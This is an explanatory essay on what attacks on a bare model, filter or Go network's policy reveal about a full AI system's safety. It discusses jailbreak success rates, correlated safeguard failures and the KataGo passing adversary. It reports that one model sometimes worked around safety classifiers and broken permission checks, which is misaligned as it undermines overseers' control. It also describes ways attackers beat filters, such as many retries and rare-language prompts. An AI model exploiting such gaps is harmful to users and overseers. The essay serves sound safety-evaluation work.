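# Attacking one part of an AI system as evidence about the safety of the whole

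## What a deployed AI system consists of, and what it means to attack one part

A deployed AI system consists of a trained neural network and the software, and sometimes machinery, that engineers build around it to prepare its inputs, check its outputs and act on them. The network is a large mathematical function that takes in an image, a text or a board position and returns a label, a reply or a move. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Somebody who talks to a chatbot or rides in a partly automated car uses the whole system, and hardly ever the network alone.

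Researchers looking for ways to make these systems fail often work on the network alone, because a network is easier to copy and query than a car. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, security researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, trace published attacks on machine-learning algorithms back to 2004. They observe that academic research concentrates on building and validating the model, although sensors, data processing and monitoring tools can each introduce weaknesses.

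The *full system* is everything deployed between an attacker's input and its effect in the world. A *part* is one element of the full system, such as the network or a filter. A *stripped-down version* is what remains after testers remove or disable one or more parts.

### Three systems and their parts

Strong programs for the board game Go combine a network with a search. The network takes the current position and returns a probability for each legal move, plus an estimate of who will win. The search uses those numbers to follow promising moves several turns ahead, runs the network on the resulting positions, and revises its estimate of the first move. After hundreds or thousands of evaluations, the program plays the move that came out best. A tester who attacks "the model" switches the search off, so the program plays the network's first choice and nothing checks whether that move loses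 the game four turns later. Researchers have attacked Go programs both with the search on and with it off.

In a driver-assistance system the chain is longer. A camera captures many frames a second, and a neural network called the detector marks objects in each frame, such as stop signs and pedestrians. A tracker links these detections over time, so the system can keep a sign in its record of the road even if the detector misses it in one frame. A planner combines the tracked objects with the car's speed and often a map to determine what the car should do. A controller turns the plan into steering and braking, and the human driver can override the system. Attacking "the model" usually means feeding single images to the detector and counting the wrong labels, which leaves out the tracker, the planner, the controller and the driver. If the tester alters image files directly, the test also leaves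 out the camera.

A commercial chatbot includes a language model with standing instructions (the system prompt) and perhaps tools such as web search. One filter screens what the user types, another screens the reply, and staff or software watch accounts for misuse. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows how much the parts around the model can matter. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When they detect one, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It sells the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company still offered one model in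 these two forms in November 2026.

Two testers who both report attacking "the model" in a chatbot may have tested different things. A tester may leave out the system prompt, run the network without its classifiers, or download a network with public weights and run it on a private computer, where nobody monitors the account. One safeguard remains in each case, because developers also train the network itself to refuse harmful requests. That training is stored in the weights, so removing it requires different weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions such a "helpful-only" version, and outside evaluators may receive the version with harmlessness training, the version without it, or both.

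### The vocabulary of adversarial testing

A *threat model* is a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what access they have. For example, the attacker might be an anonymous subscriber who wants working malware and can send messages through the public app but cannot inspect the weights. Security people call this *query access*, as distinct from *full access*, where the attacker has a copy of the model and can examine and modify it.

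The term "threat model" has two senses, and Spring and colleagues warn that the difference causes misunderstandings. In machine-learning research, researchers declare a threat model, often in mathematical form, such as a limit on how much the attacker may change each pixel. In operational security, a threat model comes from investigating what attackers can do or have done. Declared threat models are easier to analyse but can be unrealistic. Someone with permission to alter an image file can usually alter all of it, so there is little reason to expect only tiny changes.

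An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal, or the share of targets against which the attack achieves it within a fixed number of attempts. If a chatbot complies with 30 of 100 disguised harmful requests, the rate is 30%. Counting by attempts and counting by targets can give very different rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. On the same Llama 2 model, the newer method scored 89% and the older one 31%. But the older method got one response per request, while the newer one got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, from which a scoring program picked the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the probability of at least one success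 in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

They then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes replies very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each, though it used a different judge.

The right count depends on the full system. The best of 392 tries is a fair measure for an attacker who runs a downloaded model at home, since nothing limits the number of tries. The one-try figure is more relevant for a service that suspends accounts after a few flagged requests. An apparent measurement of the network therefore partly reflects an assumption about account monitoring.

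Someone or something also has to judge each response, and judges err. Chouldechova and colleagues write the rate that a tester should expect as

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One still comes out at 60% and the other at 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their outputs. This could easily affect a comparison between a bare network and a system like Fable 5, in which another model writes some of the replies.

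In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the specific defence it faces. Anthropic used a simple version on Fable 5. An automated tester worked on a short hacking task for up to 400 turns, and restarted or went back whenever the safeguards blocked it. An outside partner instead tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single requests about cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. That is a good result against a fixed list of techniques, but it is weaker evidence of how Fable 5 would hold up against an attacker who studies the classifiers first.

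*Ablation* means measuring a system with and without one part to see what that part contributes. The Anthropic system card, for example, reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations.

*Red-teaming* is structured testing in which people play the adversary to find a system's flaws, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. In the bug bounty for Fable 5, for example, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief test. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to the red enemy pieces in a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. They separate micro-level red-teaming,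 which targets the model, from macro-level red-teaming, which covers the system from the first idea to its retirement, and they think current practice focuses too much on the model.

### Learning about the part, or about the whole

An engineer might attack a stop-sign detector, without a car, to find out which image features it relies on. The result holds for that detector wherever it is installed. A claim that a particular car will drive past stop signs is about the whole system, so the experiment supports it only with further premises about the tracker, the planner and the driver.

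Computer security has long made this distinction, though not always clearly. Spring and colleagues describe a public notice from their own centre about image classifiers and similar programs trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step. It warns that attackers can make these programs misclassify inputs at will. The notice concerns an algorithm rather than a particular product. Spring and colleagues also point out that the rules of the Common Weakness Enumeration, a widely used catalogue of software flaws, do not specify whether a flaw counts if it can do no damage, for instance because the program can never run the faulty code. Guides to secure programming still advise against such code because it is fragile and a later change elsewhere in the program may expose it. Similarly, a weakness in a network may do no damage behind a good filter, but a later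 change to the system may expose it.

Developers now choose between the two purposes test by test. Anthropic runs some evaluations on Mythos 5.1 to learn what the underlying model can do, and others on Fable 5.1 to learn what an ordinary customer would meet. The card describes Mythos in that passage as having no safeguards and elsewhere as having more permissive ones, so a reader still has to check which parts were missing. The choice can decide the result. When Anthropic launched the previous generation, it described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Fable 5, which has the same weights, made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks because the classifiers stopped it. Nobody was trying to get round the classifiers in that test, so the result shows what they cover but not how well they resist attack.

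### Whether safety is a property of models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. Their best argument concerns phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email may read just like an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment or the linked page, which the model never receives. The model can write both kinds of email or refuse both. Neither more training nor preventing every jailbreak would solve this problem, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

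Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also favour monitoring accounts after the fact. They consider this far easier than judging single requests, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries together, and sometimes at the attack that followed.

The essay is mostly about misuse, and they expect its argument to apply less strongly to bias, accidents or malicious inputs. They want models to refuse to produce outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as child sexual abuse material. They also still see some use in red-teaming and safety training.

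Their biology example has held up less well than the phishing one. They played down how much a model could help bioterrorists, because the information was already on the internet and the laboratory work was the hard part. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Yet the company's countermeasures fit the essay's reasoning fairly well. At launch Fable 5 diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker model, while Anthropic planned to let vetted researchers use a version without that block. Vetting can establish who is asking and for what purpose, which a prompt cannot do reliably.

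Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe grants that the essay makes important points and that some safety measures belong in the system or its surroundings, but objects to the blanket rule. Some measures make sense at the level of the model, and finding the best place for each takes case-by-case judgement. Models with public weights are an obvious example. Whoever downloads the network decides whether to put a filter around it, so the developer's only lasting safeguards are the ones in the weights, and users may be able to train even those away. The industry seems to work at both levels, as the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the large developers' joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, covers both model-level and system-level measures.

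The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where one can answer a safety question, and O'Keefe asks where one should intervene. One can consistently train a model to refuse, test that training on the bare network, and still hold that the test doesn't determine how dangerous the product is. Engineers in older fields would find this unremarkable. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, including details such as road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models, they note, typically looks at dangers beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

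That last danger is the hardest to fit into the essay's argument. One reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where the essay appeared, asked what happens if a model does something malicious that no user requested. Another complained that the essay conflates the claim that model properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot pose a safety problem. The second complaint seems right, and some evidence now bears on it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that it had a goal of its own. Monitoring outside the model caught the behaviour, but the tendency is presumably present wherever the weights are used, including in products without such monitoring.

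## What a successful attack on a part implies about the whole

When a tester leaves out a simple filter, a little set notation is enough to work out what an attack on the bare model shows about the full system. The argument does not hold when the omitted part is a tool or memory.

### Why a filter can only remove failures

Take a chatbot that consists of a language model and a filter that reads each prompt and blocks the ones that look harmful. Let B be the set of prompts to which the bare model gives a harmful reply, and let R be the set of prompts that the filter lets through. A user gets a harmful reply only if the prompt is in both sets. The set S of prompts that make the full system fail is therefore

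S = B ∩ R, so S ⊆ B.

Every prompt that beats the full system also beats the bare model. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) count an attack on a filtered chatbot as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the reply passes the output filter, and a judge finds that the final output is harmful and serves the attacker's goal. Each extra filter adds a condition, so it may shrink the set of successful prompts but cannot enlarge it.

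A *restricting part* is one that can only block outputs or replace them with harmless ones. The replacements must be harmless because otherwise the system could fail on a prompt outside B. This would happen, for example, if the older model that takes over Fable 5's blocked requests answered one that the newer model would have refused. A filter that rewrites a prompt and passes the new version to the model isn't a restricting part, because the model then responds to a prompt that nobody tried on the bare version.

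If B is empty, S is empty too, so a chatbot built on a bare model that never gives a harmful reply will never give one either, however bad the filter is. This holds only for failures that the filter can block. Filters also reject harmless questions, and the chatbot wrongly refuses whenever the filter or the model does, so its set of wrong refusals is the union of theirs.

But a prompt in B need not be in S. Jailbreaking the bare model shows that B isn't empty, but it shows nothing about S unless we also know whether the filter lets that prompt through. Inferring from the whole to the part is safer, because a prompt that gets a harmful reply from the full chatbot would also get one from the bare model.

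The subset relation also limits success rates, as long as the inputs stay fixed. If a tester sends the same 1,000 prompts to both versions, the attack success rate against the full system cannot exceed either the rate against the bare model or the share of prompts that the filter lets through. Separate runs can break this rule slightly, because a language model doesn't always give the same reply to the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reran 700 prompts with random sampling switched off, and 6.3% of the responses still differed from the originals. Testers can avoid this problem by recording the bare model's replies once and applying the filter to the record.

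### Why a measured rate does not bound the worst case

If a tester attacks a model without its filter and gets harmful replies to 10% of the requests, the full product can fail on at most 10% of those requests when given the same prompts, since the filter can only help. Attackers will write their own prompts, so they may get harmful replies to more than 10%.

Let m be the measured rate. Let W_B be the highest rate that any attacker within the threat model could reach against the bare model, and W_S the highest rate that any such attacker could reach against the full system. Then

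m ≤ W_B and W_S ≤ W_B.

The measured success rate m is a lower bound on the bare model's worst case, W_B, and W_B is an upper bound on the system's worst case, W_S, so m does not bound W_S in either direction. If the best possible attack on the bare model succeeds 90% of the time, an m of 10% is compatible with a W_S of 80%, which would mean that both the tester and the filter were poor. It is also compatible with a W_S of 1%.

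The gap between m and W_B can be very large, because nobody can test every input. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of just 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) than particles in the known universe. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. A true upper bound on W_B would need an argument that covers every permitted input, such as a mathematical proof.

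The terms are reversed in papers that report robustness, roughly the share of attacks that fail. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes robustness measured with a strong attack as an upper bound on worst-case robustness, since the attack may have missed inputs that would have worked. It treats the same figure as a conservative estimate of robustness against attackers with less access, assuming they do no better than a well-informed tester.

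### Two imperfect parts: a worked example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 attack prompts. The model alone gives a harmful reply to 400 of them, or 40%. The filter, tested separately on the same prompts, misses 50, or 5%. The full system fails on the prompts in both groups, and the two percentages don't determine how many there are.

| Where the 50 missed prompts fall | Prompts that beat both parts | Success rate against the full system | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
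|---|---|---|---|
| None are among the 400 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| In proportion, as under independence | 20 | 2% | 87% |
| All are among the 400 | 50 | 5% | 99% |

Multiplying 0.4 by 0.05 gives the usual estimate that 2% of prompts beat both the model and the filter. This is correct if the two failures are independent, meaning that the filter is equally likely to miss prompts that beat the model and prompts that don't. Without that assumption, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 5%. It can't exceed 5% because the filter misses only 50 prompts.

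The joint rate always equals the model's failure rate multiplied by the filter's miss rate *on the prompts where the model failed*. A tester who runs the filter on just those 400 prompts can multiply the two figures without assuming anything. The error comes from using a miss rate measured on a different set of prompts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula for two parts that receive the same input:

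joint rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is zero under independence. With 40% and 5% the joint rate comes to 0.02 + 0.107ρ. The correlation cannot go above 0.28 here, since two events with such different frequencies cannot always occur together. In many fields people would call 0.28 a weak correlation. In this example it means that every single prompt the filter misses also beats the model, and the joint rate is two and a half times the figure from simple multiplication.

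Even a 2% success rate leaves little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. That figure applies to an attacker who draws prompts at random from the pool and will accept any success, but it may be far too high for one who wants the answer to a particular request. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request still have only a 2% chance of producing a success. If half the requests have a 4% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, that chance is about 49%.

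*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of every attempt on a single target failing falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many targets, that chance can fall much more slowly, as a power law, if enough of the targets are very hard. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they ran two Llama 2 models under 49 different settings. The share of prompts that succeeded on one try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Some prompts became less likely to succeed, but more went from practically no chance to a small one, which over 49 tries can add up to a substantial chance of at least one success.

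An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than any of these figures.

### Shared blind spots

Developers usually stack safeguards in the hope that they will rarely all fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten layers each fail with probability 0.1, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the probability is still 0.1, and nine of the layers add no protection. Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety methods against seven conditions under which such methods might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of these conditions are shared across methods. Their comparison is theoretical, mostly covers ways to design and train models, and doesn't estimate how strongly the failures of different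 layers are correlated.

Shared training data can make two parts fail on the same prompts, even if the parts have no direct connection. Suppose that the developer trained both the model's refusals and the filter mainly on English text, and that 100 of the 1,000 attack prompts are in a language that was rare in the data. On those 100, the model fails 90 times and the filter misses 41. On the other 900, the model fails 310 times and the filter misses only 9. The totals are the same as before, 400 and 50. Even if the failures are independent within each language, about 37 prompts in the rare language and 3 of the others get past both parts, so both fail on 4% of the prompts instead of 2%. An attacker who notices the pattern will write every prompt in the rare language and succeed 37% of the time.

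Software engineers have long faced a similar problem when they try to improve reliability by having several teams write the same program. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a repetition of the experiment in which AI coding agents wrote 48 programs to the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers again found substantial common failures. The paper argues that the problem is worse when the AI that builds a program and the AI that checks it come from the same training, and it cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models grow more capable.

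*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. The test used 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

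Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Paying for the second judge bought roughly a third of an independent layer. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, if at all.

Part of the overlap comes from the actions themselves, because some are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang's estimates of that part range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses, so it's unclear from the data how much of the overlap comes from similarities between the judges. Yang also found no coupling between the rules and the judges, but the statistical tests failed to establish that they were independent, partly because there were so few joint misses.

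Improving one part of a system may not make the whole safer. Yang added a pack of cloud-computing rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. When combined with any three of the judges, the improved rules stopped exactly the same actions as the old ones. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing safeguards separately as well as together, because if a model and its classifier miss the same harms, there may be no benefit in having both.

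Yang's figures are not worst cases, because no attacker adapted to the safeguards. Somebody who knows the rules can write a bad action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the bad actions in a collection from a field they didn't cover. A part's independence from the other parts adds little safety if it misses half of the bad actions that reach it.

### Attacking the layers one at a time

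The full system receives only one prompt at a time, and the prompt that gets a harmful request past one filter may be quite different from the prompt that gets it past another. The subset argument therefore doesn't justify allowing for adaptation by attacking each safeguard separately, with a method designed for it, and then counting the requests that got past every one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried both approaches on an older open model, Vicuna-7B, with 100 harmful requests. One of their seven safeguards, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful content, blocked nearly everything, so they also tested the other six without it. Separate attacks suggested that 47% of requests would get past all six, but 57% did when the six were attacked together. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so combining the six gave less than half the improvement that a developer would have calculated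 from the separate tests.

One smaller comparison used two safeguards that only block prompts. The separate attacks predicted a 65% success rate against the pair, but the direct attack achieved 72%. This gap can't be a real property of the pair, because any prompt that passes both filters also passes each one alone. The separate searches probably failed to find some prompts that would have worked. Two runs of the same search against the unprotected model broke overlapping but different sets of requests, with a correlation of only 0.62. Each separate result was a lower bound, and counting only the requests that appear in all of them excludes any request that even one search missed.

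### Parts that add inputs or abilities

An *extending part* gives the system new inputs, abilities or information. Examples include a web-search tool and a memory that carries notes from one conversation to the next. With such a part, the full system can fail in ways the bare model cannot.

In a test of the bare model, an input is a prompt x. Once the model can read web pages, its input is a pair (x, t), where t is text from a page that a stranger may have written. A harmless x can now produce a harmful result because of t, which no test of the bare model included. So S is no longer a subset of B, and S may not be empty even if B is. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) lists tool results, and even tool descriptions, among the inputs that attackers can tamper with.

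New abilities have the same effect on the output side. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that can create images and send email. Creating a sensitive image and saving it locally may be safe, and most uses of email are safe, but emailing that image to the wrong person is harmful. Testing either ability alone would not reveal this harm.

Some safeguards change how the model generates its reply, so they aren't restricting parts. Two of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven do this. One adds a system prompt that encourages refusals, and the other runs the model on several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and takes a vote. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. If the parts only blocked things, the assembled system would have refused only those 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard refused. These were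 failures of helpfulness, but they show that the parts were affecting one another, and such effects may not always make the system safer.

The search in a Go program can replace the network's first choice with another move, and the tracker in a car combines errors over many camera frames. Because both do more than block outputs, the subset argument doesn't cover them without further evidence.

### Four conditions for a valid inference

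If four conditions hold, a successful attack on a part is evidence that the full system fails. The attacker must be able to reach the part, the fault must pass through the other parts, removing parts must not have created the fault, and the attack must have the same goal against the part as against the full system.

To exploit a weakness in one part, an attacker must get the harmful input to that part in the deployed system. A tester with the bare model can write its entire input, while a real attacker may control only the description of one tool, and can't read the rest of the input or delete the developer's instructions. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues state as a principle that control over a component usually gives a weaker form of control over the whole. Wang and colleagues consider attacks with unrestricted queries unrealistic against a hosted service that can ban users. For models with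 public weights, they argue that many tests are too restrictive because they don't allow the attacker to retrain the model, which a realistic attacker could do.

The fault can pass through the other parts only if the successful input is in R as well as B, or the attacker can change it so that it is in both. The most direct test is to send the same input through the full system. If the attack fails there, the tester has learned only about that input, because B may contain others that the filter would miss. Changing an attack to get past a filter can also weaken its effect on the model. Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced jailbreaks avoided detection but succeeded less often, so a tester can't combine one version's best score against the model with another version's best score against the filter.

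Removing a part creates no fault if the part was a plain filter, because the model's replies are the same with or without it. Removal can create a fault if the part supplied something the model needed. For example, a model without its system prompt may break rules it would otherwise have followed, and the attack then exploits a weakness that customers never encounter. Changing the settings can have the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the system prompt and the sampling settings as part of the system under test, and some of their high success rates came from a degree of randomness that a commercial service need not offer. The obvious check is to restore the missing part and repeat the attack. Running the stripped-down version on ordinary inputs also helps, because if it misbehaves on those, the attack may not have caused the failure.

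What counts as success in a test of one part often differs from the failure claimed for the whole system, without anyone noticing. In a test of a detector, success may mean a wrong label, while the claim about the car is that it drives past a stop sign. In chatbot tests, success often just means that the model didn't refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts on political activities from a published set that researchers had used to report a success rate above 80% on two OpenAI models. They judged that answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Wang and colleagues point out that the right goal also depends on the product. A violent scene may be a failure in a maths tutor for children but what a writing tool for novelists should produce.

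## Removing the search: attacks on Go programs

Search can replace a Go network's bad move with a good one, or a good move with a bad one, so no one can tell by reasoning alone whether an attack that beats the network also beats the full program. A tester can find out by raising the amount of search in small steps, keeping everything else fixed, and counting wins at each setting.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

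### How KataGo chooses a move

Most of the evidence concerns KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu described in 2019. Its network outputs a *policy*, which is a probability for each possible move (including passing), and a *value*, which is an estimate of who will win.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network's policy and value to build a tree of possible continuations. Each step, called a *visit*, starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The program runs the network on that position and adds the resulting value to the average for every position along the path. With a single visit, the program evaluates only the current position and chooses its move from the policy. Researchers call this KataGo "without search".

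On KataGo's own turns in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest score

V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)),

where V(c) is the average value found so far below the move and P(c) is the policy's probability for it. N is the number of positions in the tree from the present one down, n(c) is the number from c down, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that have a high probability but few visits. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and follows the move with the lowest score, because a good opponent will choose whatever is worst for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

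The policy therefore guides the search, and the search relies on the value to tell good positions from bad ones. The one exception is when a line of moves ends the game, in which case the program scores the final board and uses the true result instead of an estimate.

KataGo learns by playing against itself with search switched on. Training adjusts the network's policy output to predict the result of the search and its value output to predict the winner, so the network alone is a fast and fairly good imitation of the full program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that the network alone plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, that KataGo is comparable to the best humans with 64 visits per move, and that it is superhuman beyond 128.

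### Exploitability

The *exploitability* of a program is the result that its most dangerous possible opponent would achieve against it, minus the result that perfect play by both sides would give. For a program p,

exploitability(p) = maxₐ u(a, p) − u*,

where u(a, p) is the average result of opponent a against p, and u* is the result under perfect play. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point rules out draws. If the players also swap colours after every game, perfect play gives each of them 0.5 on average. Exploitability then runs from 0, for a program that nobody can beat more than half the time, to 0.5, for one that some opponent always beats.

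Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can find the maximum over all opponents, but any particular opponent's result gives a lower bound. An adversary that wins 72% of its games therefore shows that the program's exploitability is at least 0.22. A 30% win rate leaves the exploitability unknown, since a different adversary might win every game. KataGo with search and KataGo without it count as two programs, each with its own exploitability.

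KataGo's training through self-play gave some reason to expect low figures. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training has no such guarantee, but KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, and any easy way to beat it might have appeared in one of them.

### The passing attack

The researchers' preprint of November 2022 describes an attacker who must play legal moves and can run KataGo's network on any position, but cannot read its weights. Anyone with a copy of a Go program has at least that much access. The researchers trained a second network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo that never searched. The adversary did search, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

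The best version of the adversary won 999 of 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, after training for 0.3% as many steps as KataGo. The adversary plays Go very badly. It secures one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and scatters a few weak stones there that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes before capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard for matches between computers, an area that still contains stones of both colours counts for neither player, so the adversary wins with its corner.

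Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. The adversary is therefore an attack on KataGo and not just a stronger Go program.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. To check that passing caused the losses, the researchers added a rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The same adversary then lost all 1,600 games.

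The adversary also had to reach these positions by playing against KataGo, which is harder than setting them up. The researchers built one position by hand in which any human could win with one of the sides, but KataGo, playing against itself, loses with that side 40% of the time. This position might never arise in a game against KataGo, so it shows a weakness in the program but not that anybody could exploit it.

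The preprint also reported tests of the adversary against KataGo with search. The adversary won 80% of games when KataGo used 32 visits and, with a larger search budget of its own, 54% when KataGo used 64. At 128 visits, the adversary's win rate fell below 10%. The abstract therefore reported a win rate above 50% against a near-superhuman opponent.

### The dispute over the result

Many Go players thought that KataGo had not really lost. When humans finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under those rules KataGo would have won the published games by a wide margin. Some critics also said that KataGo had trained under different rules from the ones used to score the attack.

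That last objection was mostly wrong. KataGo trains under many sets of rules, and its network receives the current rules as an input. The most common set in training was Tromp-Taylor, modified to remove dead stones from areas surrounded by stones that can never be captured. The researchers used the same modified rules, but the modification made no difference in their sample games because the surrounding stones did not meet that strict condition. They had also switched off an option that makes KataGo pass sooner to please human opponents. At least one critic withdrew the objection after working through the definitions.

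The objection still has some force, because it concerns what counts as failure. The attack achieved its stated goal, but most users would worry about a different kind of failure. Someone who uses KataGo to practise for human tournaments, for example, isn't harmed when it passes in a position that any human would score as a win.

Another critic objected that the researchers had broken one part of the system in isolation. The comment has since disappeared, but Adam Gleave, who managed the project, quoted it in a reply. He distinguished systems in which the policy has to be robust by itself from systems in which it is only a component. By that distinction, the 99.9% result is bad news for anyone who deploys such a network without search, perhaps because there is no time for it, but it shows little about KataGo as people normally run it.

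Others went further and argued that a network which trains alongside a search should suggest promising moves and never needs to learn what the search will refute. Teaching it to recognise every bizarre trap, they said, would use up capacity that makes it stronger in ordinary games, and a few visits of search already catch the traps. KataGo's design follows similar reasoning for *ladders*, chases across the board in which each side has only one sensible move at a time. Go networks have trouble with ladders, so KataGo works them out with a hard-coded routine and gives the network the answer as an input.

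The researchers' later tests with very simple opponents support this argument. One opponent, which plays random moves around the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, and it won every game against an earlier KataGo network without search. None of the simple opponents did well once KataGo searched with four visits. A tester who reported only the results without search would have given the false impression that a superhuman program often loses to random moves.

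But the argument does not account for how KataGo learns. Training teaches the policy network to imitate the search, so the network also learns from every correction the search makes in a training game. If KataGo had often met passing traps in self-play, the network would probably have learned to avoid them. The researchers conjectured that the games against the adversary looked very different from anything in self-play. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the network's only gaps are in what search handles, search should protect the full program, but if the gaps are in positions that seldom arise in self-play, search may be little help with some of them.

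Contrary to a related complaint about the test, removing the search doesn't take the network outside the conditions its developers trained it for. The network still receives each position in the same form, and only the program's use of the output changes. Without the search, the program still plays strong Go against ordinary opponents, so the missing search can't fully explain the losses. The adversary takes the network outside its training conditions by steering the game into strange positions, and an adversary can do that whether or not the search is on.

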